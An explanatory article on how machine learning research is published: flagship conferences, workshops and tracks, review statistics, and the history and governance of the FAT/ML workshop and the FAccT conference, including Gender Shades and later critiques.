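# Standalone conferences for fairness and AI safety research: FAccT, SaTML, IASEAI and the alternatives

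## Conferences, workshops and tracks in machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn from data. Its researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. The flagship conferences, all large and general in scope, are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Research on the harms and risks of machine learning, from discrimination in lending software to AI systems that escape human control, often began in small workshops attached to these conferences. Some of the communities that formed there later founded their own conferences, such as FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, while others stayed within a larger meeting. A community that leaves gains control over what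 it publishes but may lose the attention of the researchers who build the systems it studies.

### Why conferences matter more than journals

In computer science, a paper at one of the main conferences counts as a finished publication. These conferences review full papers, reject most of them and publish the rest in formal proceedings. In most other sciences, a result counts once a journal has published it, and researchers use conferences to discuss work in progress.

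Speed is one reason, since a journal can send a paper through several rounds of revision with no fixed end, while a conference decides by a set date. For its 2026 main track, NeurIPS set a submission deadline of May 6 and promised decisions by September 24, for a meeting in December. Even that is slow by the field's standards. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) argues that an annual cycle struggles to keep up with research that goes out of date so quickly. Many researchers therefore post a preprint, a free online version, long before the conference meets, but they still need the conference for attention and credit.

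Machine learning has respected journals, but their authors come to conferences to find readers. NeurIPS runs a Journal Track for papers that a journal has already accepted, and NeurIPS (2026) gave increased visibility as a purpose of the track. It announced 88 papers for that year, 64 of them from a single journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

The credit matters most to people looking for work. In a September 2026 post on its submission policies, ICLR said that peer review serves to pick out findings that deserve broad attention, improve papers, give outsiders a reason to trust them, and help institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power. ICLR conceded that a paper's true impact often shows only years later. Hiring committees cannot wait that long, so they treat the conference's name as an early sign of quality.

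### What happens to a paper at a flagship conference

Authors upload an anonymous manuscript to OpenReview, a website that many machine learning conferences use for reviewing. The program chairs, who run paper selection, first reject submissions that break the rules, which is called desk rejection. The remaining papers go to reviewers, most of them researchers who work unpaid, and each paper typically gets three to five scores, according to *Rejoinder: The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2026). The authors respond to the criticism in writing, and the reviewers may change their scores. An area chair, a senior reviewer who oversees a group of papers, then recommends acceptance or rejection. At NeurIPS, a senior area chair checks that recommendation, and the program chairs look at borderline and unusual cases.

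Review scores guide acceptance decisions but don't determine them. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* describes accepting papers that an area chair had supported over the reviewers' objections, and rejecting some highly rated papers after an area chair found a serious flaw late in the process.

An accepted paper is archival, meaning that it appears in the proceedings, counts as a publication and normally cannot be published again elsewhere. An author also presents it at the meeting, usually by standing beside a poster for an hour or two. A few papers are designated "spotlights", and fewer still are presented as talks, or "orals". RIKEN AIP (2025), a Japanese AI research center, reported 4,525 posters, 688 spotlights and 77 orals for the main track of NeurIPS 2025.

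The acceptance rate, the share of submitted papers that a conference accepts, is the usual measure of how selective it is, but the rate depends heavily on which papers count as submitted. ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions to its 2026 conference. The chairs desk-rejected 779 of these, authors withdrew another 5,042, and the conference accepted 5,355. ICLR gave its acceptance rate as 27.4%, which counts all valid submissions. Leaving out the desk rejections raises the rate to 28.6%, and counting only the 13,763 papers that received a final decision raises it to 38.9%. A smaller venue that reports 38% may therefore be as selective as ICLR or much less selective, depending on which submissions it counts.

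### What scale does to reviewing and visibility

NeurIPS as a whole received 1,678 submissions in 2014, the year of the first workshop on fairness in machine learning, according to *The ML Community Must Build an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem* (2025). Its main track received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, when it accepted 5,290. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) cites RIKEN figures of 30,709 submissions in 2026, 42% more than in 2025, and 7,900 acceptances.

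Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 takes 184,000 hours, or 92 years of full-time work, assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review. The 2025 conference had 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs, or about 13 papers for each area chair and 108 for each senior area chair. To fill the posts, the program chairs accepted more self-nominated area chairs, so more of them were new to the job. The program chairs also admitted that the conference's topics had become so broad that existing reviewers might not be qualified to judge some of them, especially where a community of experts was still forming. This problem can affect work on fairness or safety, which may rely on law or social science as much as on experiments.

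Acceptance at NeurIPS depends partly on chance. The conference tested this in 2014 and 2021 by giving a sample of submissions to two independent committees. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Random decisions would have made the two lists overlap by about a quarter, so the reviewers were judging quality to some extent, but a decent paper could easily have received the opposite decision. The experiments don't suggest that growth made decisions less consistent, because submissions rose more than fivefold between them and the overlap barely changed. They don't cover the period after 2021, when submissions more than tripled again.

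The role of venue capacity in rejections is also disputed. *Want Better ML Reviews? Stop Asking Nicely and Start Incentivizing with a Credit System* (2026) argues that conferences may reject acceptable papers because they lack space, and points to senior area chairs who publicly objected to such rejections. The program chairs of NeurIPS 2025 responded to similar complaints by saying that they had ended up comfortably below their venue's limit and that space played a negligible role. Both accounts could be accurate if some senior area chairs, who saw individual cases rather than the totals, believed they had a quota to meet.

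Accepted papers can still go unnoticed. Spending one minute on each of the 7,900 main-track papers at NeurIPS 2026 would take more than 130 hours, and the meeting lasts a week. The meeting is also split between a main site in Sydney and official satellites in Atlanta and Paris, according to its October newsletter (NeurIPS, 2026). A talk helps a paper stand out, but only one submission in 280 earned one in 2025, and committees agree even less about the top papers than about the rest. In the 2021 experiment, each committee picked between 25 and 29 papers for a spotlight or a talk, and the committees had only three in common.

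### What happens to a paper at a workshop

A workshop is a one- or two-day meeting on a particular theme at a larger conference. The conference chooses its workshops from proposals, usually for one year at a time, and each workshop's organizers choose its papers.

A community that relies on workshops has to compete for a slot every year, and slots are hard to win. NeurIPS (2026) reported accepting 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals, or about 22%, a lower rate than for papers in the main track. At least two reviewers read each proposal, and they considered the speakers and organizers as well as the science. The workshop chairs also balanced the program across research areas, so a good proposal in a crowded area could lose to a weaker one elsewhere. Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues write in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* that competition has grown along with the logistical constraints.

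A workshop is far easier for authors. The organizers issue their own call for papers and recruit their own reviewers, often a few dozen people who know the subject. Submissions are short, and so is the wait. For 2026, NeurIPS suggested a workshop paper deadline of August 29, almost four months after the main track closed. The papers are usually non-archival, so authors can present their work without formally publishing it and still send it to a conference or journal. The NeuroAI Workshop at NeurIPS 2024, for example, took papers of up to five pages and encouraged authors to submit short versions of papers under review at the main conference.

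A workshop's audience is small, made up of people who care about the topic and some curious visitors who are at the conference for other reasons. Reaching those visitors is the main advantage of a workshop for a young field. A workshop paper adds a line to a student's CV, but hiring committees give it much less weight than a conference paper.

### The four arrangements

Between the workshop and the fully independent conference lie two intermediate forms, and the main difference among all four is who makes the decisions.

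| Arrangement | Dates and place | Scope | Reviewers | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Host conference | Organizers propose, host approves | Organizers recruit them | Host collects registration fees and provides the room; organizers may find sponsors for extras |
| Track | Host conference | Host, through the track's call for papers | Track chairs, whom the host appoints | Host's budget |
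| Co-located conference | Follow the host's | Its own committee | Its own committee | By agreement with the host |
| Standalone venue | Its own committee | Its own committee | Its own committee | Its own budget, or that of a parent society, including any loss |

A track is a part of a conference with its own call for papers or reviewing rules. Its papers count as papers of that conference, so authors get full credit for publishing there. In 2025, NeurIPS had three paper tracks, each with its own chairs and criteria: the main program, datasets and benchmarks, and position papers, which argue for a view. The 2026 rules forbid submitting a paper to two tracks or moving it to another track later. AAAI, a large general AI conference, has an alignment track for research on making AI systems do what people intend. A track suits work that would fare badly under the usual reviewing criteria, but the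 host conference can change the track at will. The 2025 NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track became "Evaluations and Datasets" a year later.

Workshop organizers have more freedom over content, but the host conference sets the dates. For 2026, ICML set July 10 and 11 as its workshop days and left organizers to handle content, publicity and running the program. A co-located conference has its own committee and proceedings but meets at the same time and place as a larger conference, so people can attend both on one trip. A standalone conference, such as FAccT, has its own dates, peer review and governance. Its organizers can admit lawyers as reviewers or move the meeting to another continent without anyone else's approval, but they must also find sponsors, sign the venue contract and persuade people to make a separate trip.

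### How venues are ranked

A new conference starts without a reputation, and universities often judge it through one of three public systems.

CORE, a ranking started by an Australasian association of computing departments, grades conferences A*, A, B or C. Panels of academics set the grades using citation data and evidence about who publishes at a conference and who helps run it. All three flagships hold an A*. The panels revise the grades only every few years, so a young conference may have no grade, or keep a low one after it has improved.

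CSRankings ranks university departments by counting the papers their faculty publish at a fixed list of selective conferences, which includes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a professor with three co-authors earns a quarter of a point. Papers at other conferences add nothing to a department's score, however good they are.

Google Scholar's h5-index is based only on citations. It is the largest number *h* such that *h* of the papers a venue published in the last five complete years have at least *h* citations each. A venue's size strongly affects its score. If a conference published 400 papers in five years and exactly 40 of them have 40 or more citations, its h5-index is 40. A conference ten times larger whose papers are cited equally often would have 400 papers with 40 or more citations, and its index would be well over 40, even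 though its typical paper is cited no more often. A venue with 400 papers could never score above 400, while NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025 alone.

### Measuring reach

A venue's reach is how widely its work is seen by researchers who publish at flagship conferences, which is different from its ranking. Four measures give some indication of reach, but each can mislead.

The simplest overlap to count is the number of a venue's authors who also publish at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. But someone can publish at both without bringing ideas from one to the other, for instance by sending fairness work to one and work on faster training to the other. The number also tends to rise as the flagship conferences grow, since a conference that accepts 7,900 papers will include more authors from other venues.

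Citations are better evidence that someone used the work, especially if one counts only those from flagship papers. But they also partly reflect the size of the citing field. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, which draws on CSRankings data, found almost exponential growth in AI publications over the past decade, while computer science theory and systems grew fairly steadily. A paper on a topic close to AI's center can therefore collect more citations than a better one on a small topic. Preprints also make it harder to attribute citations to a venue, because a reader may have found the paper online and never noticed where it appeared.

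Total headcounts are easy to find but not very informative, because they don't show how many visitors normally work on other topics. Thousands of such people attend a flagship conference, but most never walk past a given poster. Travel costs and visas also keep away people who would have been interested.

Career credit is the reward an author gets for a paper in hiring, promotion and grants. It affects reach because young researchers avoid sending their best work where it won't count. Committees judge credit in private and by local custom, so rankings often have to serve as a proxy. ICLR's rules for 2027 are an unusually open example of giving credit by venue. Authors who have never published at a major conference in AI or a neighboring field such as robotics may submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. The limit applies even to researchers who have published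 for ten years at conferences outside ICLR's list, and ICLR acknowledged that it could constrain established interdisciplinary researchers.

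## From the FAT/ML workshop to the first FAT* conference, 2014–2018

The first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FAT/ML, took place in Montreal on December 12, 2014, during NeurIPS. Solon Barocas, who has a doctorate in media and communication, organized it with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. In February 2018 Barocas chaired the first FAT*, a standalone conference on the same themes that drew 450 people. The asterisk, pronounced "star", is a wildcard, because the conference covered machine learning and any other field where the same problems arise.

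FAT* grew out of several workshops, including FAT/ML, which met at NeurIPS only once and continued after FAT* began. The usual short history, that FAT/ML outgrew NeurIPS and became its own conference, is therefore misleading.

### The Montreal workshop

In early 2014 President Obama ordered a 90-day White House review of big data. The reviewers warned that decisions based on such data could discriminate even when nobody intended it, and recommended building up the technical expertise to stop this. In their workshop abstract, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, Hardt and Barocas presented the workshop as a response to that recommendation.

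Most of the questions in the NeurIPS program entry were technical and concerned classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who won't. The organizers asked how a classifier could stay accurate without discriminating and what a useful mathematical definition of fairness would look like. They asked whether a classifier could still work once the public knew which signals it relied on, and whether an outsider could test its compliance with a policy. They also wanted participants to work through the legal and ethical issues together.

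Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who was writing a book on the subject, described the workshop in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She was delighted that it had happened at all. When she left a technology job in 2011 to study these questions, she knew of nobody else working on them, and now people from law, computer science and policy were meeting to compare ideas.

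Some talks described experiments on real systems. Michael Tschantz presented a study he did with Anupam Datta, using fake web users who differed only in gender. Google showed the "men" far more ads promising jobs that paid over $200,000. The ads were mostly for career coaching, so the advertisers may have chosen a male audience themselves.

Other speakers proposed remedies. Sorelle Friedler presented research with Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian on models that sort job applications. Deleting race from the data doesn't remove the bias, because other details, such as zip code, are correlated with race. They suggested ranking people within each group and keeping only that ranking, so that a woman in the top tenth of women counts the same as a man in the top tenth of men. O'Neil noted approvingly that this is essentially affirmative action. Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed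 encrypted records that would prove an organization had applied the same algorithm to everyone, although the algorithm itself could still be unfair.

Participants also discussed policy. David Robinson and Harlan Yu talked about their work with civil rights groups in Washington, and O'Neil's panel ended in an argument over whether credit scoring models should be open source.

### Five editions and their hosts

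| Edition | Date | Place | Met alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | December 12, 2014 | Montreal | NeurIPS |
| Second | July 11, 2015 | Lille | ICML |
| Third | November 18, 2016 | New York | Two meetings on data transparency |
| Fourth | August 2017 | Halifax | Almost certainly KDD, a data mining conference |
| Fifth | July 14–15, 2018 | Stockholm | ICML |

In Lille, FAT/ML was one of 20 workshops at ICML and one of nine that Saturday, according to the program booklet, *32nd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2015). Friedler, Scheidegger, Venkatasubramanian, Kroll and Hanna Wallach, who had all contributed to the Montreal program, joined Barocas and Hardt as organizers. The organizers invited 12 speakers, seven from European institutions, three from American ones and two from Japanese ones.

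The third workshop met at New York University rather than at a machine learning conference, alongside the Data Transparency Lab's conference and a new academic workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency (DAT). In its *Call for Papers*, FAT/ML asked for four-page papers and especially welcomed work that connected with studies of systems already in use, the specialty of the other two meetings. The UnBias research project was already calling the workshop a "community conference" in *Algorithms transparency and accountability in the digital economy event* (2016), its notes on a discussion at the European Parliament.

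The fourth edition was in Halifax, Canada, according to the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems' publication list, *(F)airness, (A)ccountability, (T)ransparency and (E)xplainability in Data-driven Decision Systems*. KDD met in the same city from August 13 to 17, according to ACM's *KDD 2017 Showcases the Latest in Data Science and Machine Learning* (2017). Skirpan and Gorelick's *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning* (2017), a short paper from that month, also has KDD's name in its header.

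FAT/ML continued after the first FAT* conference. Its fifth workshop, held five months later, returned to ICML for two days with a special emphasis on causal inference, the study of what produces an outcome rather than what merely predicts it. FAT/ML also teamed up with three workshops on interpretable and explainable AI. IJCAI's *Workshops*, the workshop program of a general AI conference in Stockholm that month, lists the four as a three-day "federation". There was also talk of a return to NeurIPS, where the *Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI* described its 2018 meeting as a complement to a FATML proposal.

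The organizers don't seem to have published attendance figures for any of the five workshops, so there is no good way to tell how fast the audience grew. Individual papers are easier to trace. MPI-SWS lists five that its researchers presented at FAT/ML between 2015 and 2017, and three of these also appeared at archival conferences. One, on building fairness constraints into a classifier, was presented at the Lille workshop in July 2015 and at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, in April 2017. Another was presented at the New York workshop and then at the main conference on web research, where it earned an honorable mention for best paper. The third appeared at NeurIPS within four months of the Halifax workshop.

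For technical work like this, the workshop was enough. Authors got early comments from specialists there, then published at an established venue for credit, so the case for FAT* had to rest on something else.

### The other workshops behind FAT*

Researchers in other parts of computer science had started similar meetings. In 2016, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Alan Mislove organized the workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency (DAT). Narayanan explained in a post for CITP, Princeton's technology policy center, titled *The workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*, that FAT/ML developed techniques for people who build algorithmic systems, while DAT analyzed existing systems, usually from the outside. DAT's committee included specialists in internet measurement, security, law and media studies. Narayanan disliked the usual conference talk, in which a speaker mumbles through slides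 while the audience looks at laptops, so at DAT other participants did most of the talking about each paper.

The two groups already helped each other with practical matters. DAT had planned to meet at Columbia University but couldn't find a suitable venue there within its budget. Barocas helped it find space at New York University, according to CITP's *Sign up now for the first workshop on Data and Algorithmic Transparency*.

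In April 2017, web researchers held their own *Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency on the Web* in Perth. On August 31, Michael Ekstrand and Amit Sharma held FATREC, the *Workshop on Responsible Recommendation*, at RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, which suggest films, products or news. Its stated goal was a research agenda for socially responsible recommendation. Another workshop, Ethics in NLP, covered natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.

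Attending all of these workshops in 2017 would have meant going to Perth in April, Halifax in mid-August and RecSys at the end of August. Each workshop belonged to a different technical field, and moving them all to NeurIPS or ICML would have suited only the machine learning researchers.

The organizers of these workshops then took posts at FAT*. According to the FAT* committee list, Barocas was general chair, and Friedler ran paper selection with Christo Wilson of Northeastern University. Narayanan helped chair the track on measurement and audits, and Ekstrand helped chair the one that included recommender systems. Mislove and Sharma served on the program committee, as did five of the twelve speakers from Lille. The chairs reused wording from earlier calls for papers and thanked the organizers of FAT/ML, the Perth workshop and Ethics in NLP for it.

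### Why the founders wanted a conference

The August 2017 announcement, *FAT conference on fairness accountability and transparency*, gave the spread of machine learning as the reason for the new meeting. Automated systems could entrench biases, make it harder for people to contest decisions, and widen the gap between what companies and people know about each other. The founders wanted an annual conference where a diverse community could work together on these problems.

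The workshops lacked a publication that scholars outside computer science could use, and the founders addressed this in the FAT* call for papers. Authors could choose between archival and non-archival submission, and only the abstract of a non-archival paper went into the proceedings. The founders added the non-archival option for people such as legal scholars and social scientists, who publish mainly in journals. Reviewers applied the same standard to both kinds of paper and did not know which kind they were reading.

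The founders also wanted reviewers who understood each paper, so they divided submissions into six topics, from theory and security to law, policy and social science, and gave each topic its own chairs. One of the chairs for law and social science was danah boyd, a Microsoft researcher and the founder of the institute Data & Society. She told a mailing list of internet researchers that a new conference was emerging "after multiple years as a workshop" and pointed out the non-archival option to anyone who planned to submit to a journal.

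The call also included ethics rules. Authors who experimented on users or deployed systems had to follow basic principles such as minimizing harm, and approval from a university ethics board might not be enough. The committee could weigh a study's ethics alongside its technical quality. Workshops can set such rules too, but FAT* could apply them to full papers that counted as publications.

The reasons the founders gave in public all concerned the people and disciplines they hoped to bring in. None of these texts mentions a shortage of slots at NeurIPS or ICML, or reviewers there who treated fairness papers badly, though such frustrations may well have existed in private.

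World Science Festival's 2018 biography, *Solon Barocas*, later described the standalone conference's aim as tackling these issues "across computer science", which fits the merger of several workshops but leaves out the lawyers and social scientists. Hope's much later essay, *From Fair, Accountable, Transparent Technology to a Science of Ethics*, attributes the founding partly to scandals over racial bias in housing ads and in software that predicts reoffending. Those scandals probably enlarged the audience, but they don't explain the community well, because it had been meeting since 2014 and cited a White House report as its prompt. Hope also calls the 2018 meeting an ACM conference, but FAT* joined the ACM, the main professional society for computing, only for its second edition.

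### The first conference

The first FAT* conference took place on February 23 and 24, 2018, at New York University's law school, in cooperation with the school's Technology Law and Policy Clinic. FAT* (2018) announced in January that it expected more than 450 academics, policymakers and practitioners and would stream the talks live. Ekstrand wrote in *CFP*, the call for the following year's conference, that the event had sold out with 450 attendees.

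A committee of 46 selected 17 papers. Ekstrand put the acceptance rate at 25%, which implies about 68 submissions, though he didn't say whether the rate counts desk-rejected papers. ICML had accepted 26% of its submissions in 2015, so by this measure FAT* in its first year was about as selective as a flagship conference. The comparison is rough, since the two drew on very different groups of authors.

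The 17 papers filled five sessions, held one at a time, so a speaker at FAT* could address the whole conference, which almost nobody at NeurIPS gets to do. The organizers paired speakers with discussants from other fields. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor of government and technology, gave the first keynote, and the law scholar Jason Schultz responded. On the second day, the law professor Deborah Hellman asked what makes discrimination wrong, with the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork as her discussant.

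Four of the six tutorials were meant to translate between disciplines. In one, a public defender, a statistician and an entrepreneur explained pre-trial detention, the jailing of people awaiting trial, to computer scientists. In another, Narayanan explained 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and their politics to social scientists.

The committee gave two best paper awards, one for a technical contribution and one for technical work with an interdisciplinary side. The first went to Aditya Krishna Menon and Robert Williamson for *The cost of fairness in binary classification*. Requiring a classifier to be fair can make it less accurate, and they worked out the size of that loss and gave an algorithm for managing it. Alexandra Chouldechova and three colleagues won the second for a case study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection staff used a risk prediction model to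 help decide which hotline calls to investigate. Friedler said the study's combination of statistics and social context was the kind of work FAT* hoped to encourage.

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook Research and the software company H2O.ai funded the first FAT*. Its papers appeared in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), which also publishes ICML's papers, so the conference stayed close to machine learning in at least this respect. Two of the 17 papers take up only one page each in PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018), as one would expect of non-archival papers. One is about the legal right to an explanation of an automated decision. The other, with two authors from a policy organization, is about the limits of software that moderates social media. If both were non-archival, the option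 served the authors it was meant for.

### "Gender Shades"

The best-known paper from the conference, *Gender Shades*, won neither award. In it, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, which gave them a good balance of men and women with darker and lighter skin.

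The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru found the full gap because they looked at gender and skin type together. Comparing all women with all men would have shown a smaller difference, because the much better results for lighter-skinned women would have raised women's average accuracy.

PMLR published the volume on January 21, according to PMLR's *FAT\* 2018 Proceedings* (2018). When Buolamwini and Gebru gave their talk a month later, they reported that some of the companies had already responded by improving their software. Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test for a 2019 paper. All three companies had released new versions, whose error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower.

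A paper in the first volume of an unknown conference led large companies to change their products within about a year. This is weak evidence about the conference's influence on researchers who publish at flagship conferences, because the companies had a commercial reason to respond to a public test of their products wherever it appeared. A mathematical paper in the same volume would not have had that advantage.

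### Benthall's critique

Sebastian Benthall, a research scientist at New York University, described a split among attendees over the improved software in an April 2018 blog post, *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*. Some saw a victory for fair representation, while others found it hard to celebrate more effective surveillance. Benthall thought the conference had glossed over the disagreement.

He liked FAT* and expected it to do well, but he complained that too many of its researchers turned ethical questions into mathematics. He gave Menon and Williamson's prize-winning paper as the prime example. He argued that researchers had already shown the limits of this approach mathematically, by proving that several reasonable definitions of fairness contradict each other.

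For example, suppose a court uses software that labels defendants high or low risk, and that in each of two groups, 60% of the people labeled high risk and 20% of those labeled low risk go on to reoffend. The labels mean the same thing for both groups, which is one definition of fairness. Suppose also that 40 of 100 people in group A reoffend, and 30 of 100 in group B. The software must then label 50 people in group A and 25 in group B as high risk. Since 40% of these people don't reoffend, it wrongly labels as high risk 20 of the 60 people in group A who don't reoffend (33%), but only 10 of the 70 in group B (14%). The software is unfair by a second definition, which requires such errors to be equally common in both groups. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the software predicts perfectly, it can't satisfy every definition of this kind. Benthall concluded that choosing between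 them is a political decision that can't be made through computer science.

He also thought researchers at the conference had picked easy targets. Few papers directly criticized the big technology companies, and many looked at software used by city governments. He suspected the companies' power was the reason, though he didn't mention that Google and Facebook had helped pay for the event. He thought well-meaning people were applying technical "band-aids" to social and economic problems. He suggested adding a J for justice to the conference's name. The technology law scholar Michael Veale had proposed an R for reflexivity, meaning that researchers examine their own assumptions.

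Benthall was less accurate about who ran FAT*. He wrote that many of the committee chairs were law professors, but only one of the 15 people who chaired the six tracks was, Ryan Calo. Lawyers were more visible among the local organizers and on the wider committee. The correction helps his argument, because computer scientists had even more influence over which papers were selected than he supposed.

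Skirpan and Gorelick had already made this argument at the time of the Halifax workshop. They divided the field's work into three questions: whether it is fair to build a given system at all, whether there is a fair way to build it, and whether its results are fair. They found that researchers had mostly worked on the last two, and they urged engineers to involve the vulnerable communities that these systems affect.

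None of the organizers seems to have answered Benthall directly. In 2019, however, the organizers of the 2020 conference acknowledged similar criticism in ACM FAT*'s *CRAFT Call*, which invited proposals for a new set of sessions. They noted that the field's success had drawn attention to the limits of pursuing fairness through computing techniques, and that social problems might require broader approaches. The sessions they chose included "Burn, Dream and Reboot!", according to ACM FAT*'s *2020 program* (2020), although the chairs still described the program as a whole as centered on computer science.

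## FAccT since 2019: governance, scope and growth

FAT* affiliated with the ACM in January 2019 and took the name FAccT a year later. It has grown from 17 papers at the first conference to 325 in 2026. Its organizers choose their own leaders, dates, topics and reviewers, which no workshop or track can do in full. They still rely on the ACM to cover losses and on sponsors for a large part of the budget, and sponsorship has caused some of the community's sharpest arguments.

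### Who runs the conference

The bylaws FAccT adopted on January 8, 2020 treat the ACM as an "affiliate", a partner in hosting the conference. The ACM publishes the proceedings, approves each year's budget and applies its own rules on matters such as research ethics, but it doesn't choose the organizers or the papers. According to Barocas and Hildebrandt's *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (2023), it also covers any shortfall and keeps any surplus. The ACM's fee in 2022 was $110,000, about a seventh of that year's costs.

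An executive committee of seven to nine people oversees FAccT from year to year. Members serve a single three-year term, and most have already helped organize a FAccT conference. A larger steering committee is formally advisory, but it approves the proposed hosts and location and can change the bylaws by a two-thirds majority if at least half its members vote. Anyone in the community can nominate new steering committee members, but a panel drawn from both committees selects them. Other attendees can speak at the annual town hall, but the bylaws give them no vote.

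The bylaws also let the executive committee change the conference's name once without the usual vote, and FAT* became FAccT on January 25, 2020.

Organizers of an independent conference have to handle tasks that workshop organizers don't, such as choosing dates. For 2026, FAccT's organizers wanted to meet in Montréal in June, but two public holidays fell on Wednesdays. FAccT explained that the conference had to overlap with a holiday, a weekend or another major conference, such as ICML in July. The organizers chose June 25 to 28, a Thursday to a Sunday.

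### The strategic plan and its limits

The strategic plan that FAccT (2019) ratified on January 31 of that year has eight goals. The conference should be a top-tier place to publish and a home for computer scientists and people from the other disciplines its work requires. It should lead on diversity, grow without losing quality or cohesion, and keep a modest tone, given how serious its subject is. The fifth goal is independent governance, "not beholden to anyone". The remaining two goals, on scope and on contact with the rest of computer science, are the most relevant to what a community gains or loses by leaving the flagship conferences.

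The plan describes the scope as a "big tent" around a core of research on the sociotechnical problems of computational decision-making systems. "Sociotechnical" means that a problem involves both the software and the people and institutions around it. The organizers welcomed work on any kind of system, using any method from mathematical theory to interviews. The problems had to be realistic over the near term, which excluded "purely hypothetical" ones, and the work had to engage deeply with their social side.

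These two limits excluded much of the research on risks from future AI. An audit of a hiring program already in use fits the scope, but a proof about how a future system might resist being switched off does not, because the system doesn't exist and the proof may never mention an institution. Even a paper on making an existing language model harder to trick could fall outside the scope if it covered only the engineering. Such limits are reasonable because reviewers can check claims about existing systems against evidence, and a new conference needs a recognizable subject. But some dangers are best studied before they are realistic, and researchers who wanted to do that had to publish elsewhere.

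The executive committee agreed to revisit the goals at least every five years, so a review was due by January 2024. No new plan seems to have followed. FAccT's page of governing documents still dates the plan to January 2019, and the only revision noted in the plan is the new name.

The calls for papers have changed more. The program chairs of the 2025 conference made supporting a broad range of research their main goal, and FAccT announced a longer list of topics for that purpose. In its 2027 call, FAccT invites research in "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing". The topics include sociotechnical approaches to AI safety, value alignment, and red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system misbehave. FAccT no longer asks for problems that are realistic in the near term, but it still excludes "purely hypothetical concerns" and work that does not engage deeply with the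 social side.

Much AI safety research could now meet the first of those conditions, since researchers can test for deception or sabotage in existing models rather than hypothetical ones. The requirement for social engagement is probably the bigger obstacle, because many safety papers report only how a model behaved in an experiment. The program chairs have therefore made the conference more open to safety researchers who study how organizations and users deal with AI than to those who work on the models alone.

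Goal 8 is to "avoid being an island". The founders wanted FAccT's researchers and the rest of computer science to engage with each other's work, but the plan includes no measure of success. The program chairs' reports for 2025 and 2026 give figures for submissions, reviewers and subject areas, but not for how many authors also publish at flagship conferences or how many attendees normally work on other topics, which would show whether FAccT is meeting this goal.

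### Growth

| Year | Submissions | Desk rejections | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 68 | – | 17 | 25% | – |
| 2024 | 725 | – | About 175 | 24.1% | – |
| 2025 | 812 | 48 | 218 | 26.8% | Almost 700 |
| 2026 | 985 | 52 | 325 | 33.0% | 640 |

The program chairs' reports give the figures for 2024 and 2025 (FAccT, 2025) and for 2026 (FAccT, 2026). The rates for 2025 and 2026 count every submission, including desk rejections. Without desk rejections, the 2026 rate is 34.8%.

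FAccT was about as selective as the flagship conferences in 2024 and 2025, but less selective in 2026. By the same measure, ICLR accepted 27.4% of its submissions in 2026, and the NeurIPS main track accepted 24.5% in 2025. FAccT is also still small. The NeurIPS main track accepted about 24 times as many papers as FAccT did in 2025.

That size puts FAccT at a disadvantage in Google Scholar's h5-index, but it has a strong reputation in its own field. The UT Austin School of Information (2026) called it the leading interdisciplinary venue for research on the social impacts of algorithmic systems, though it did so while announcing its own researchers' papers at the conference. A hiring committee in a machine learning department may not share that view.

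### How the 2026 papers were selected

The 2026 conference introduced a revision stage, which is common at journals but unusual at machine learning conferences. Papers were due on January 13. After 52 desk rejections, each of the remaining 933 papers went to three reviewers and an area chair. Authors saw the reviews on February 20 and had three days to reply.

The area chairs then accepted 109 papers outright and sent 304 back for revision, which left about 520 rejections. Authors had three and a half weeks to revise their papers, with one extra page and a cover letter to explain the changes. The same reviewers then had little more than a week to read the new versions. They and the area chairs accepted 216 of these (71%), so two-thirds of the papers at the conference had been revised this way.

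The program chairs attributed the higher acceptance rate to good submissions and to the revisions. The revisions are a plausible explanation. At the 2025 rate, the chairs would have accepted about 264 papers, at most about 155 of them from the revised group. The other 61 or so accepted from that group may have been papers that reviewers would once have turned down for faults that could be fixed in a month. But reviewers may also find it harder to reject a paper when its authors have just made the changes they asked for, and the figures can't separate the two effects.

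Some authors made the requested changes and were understandably annoyed when their papers were still rejected. The program chairs replied that a revision can expose old problems or make a paper less coherent. They advised their successors to warn authors that making the requested changes does not guarantee acceptance.

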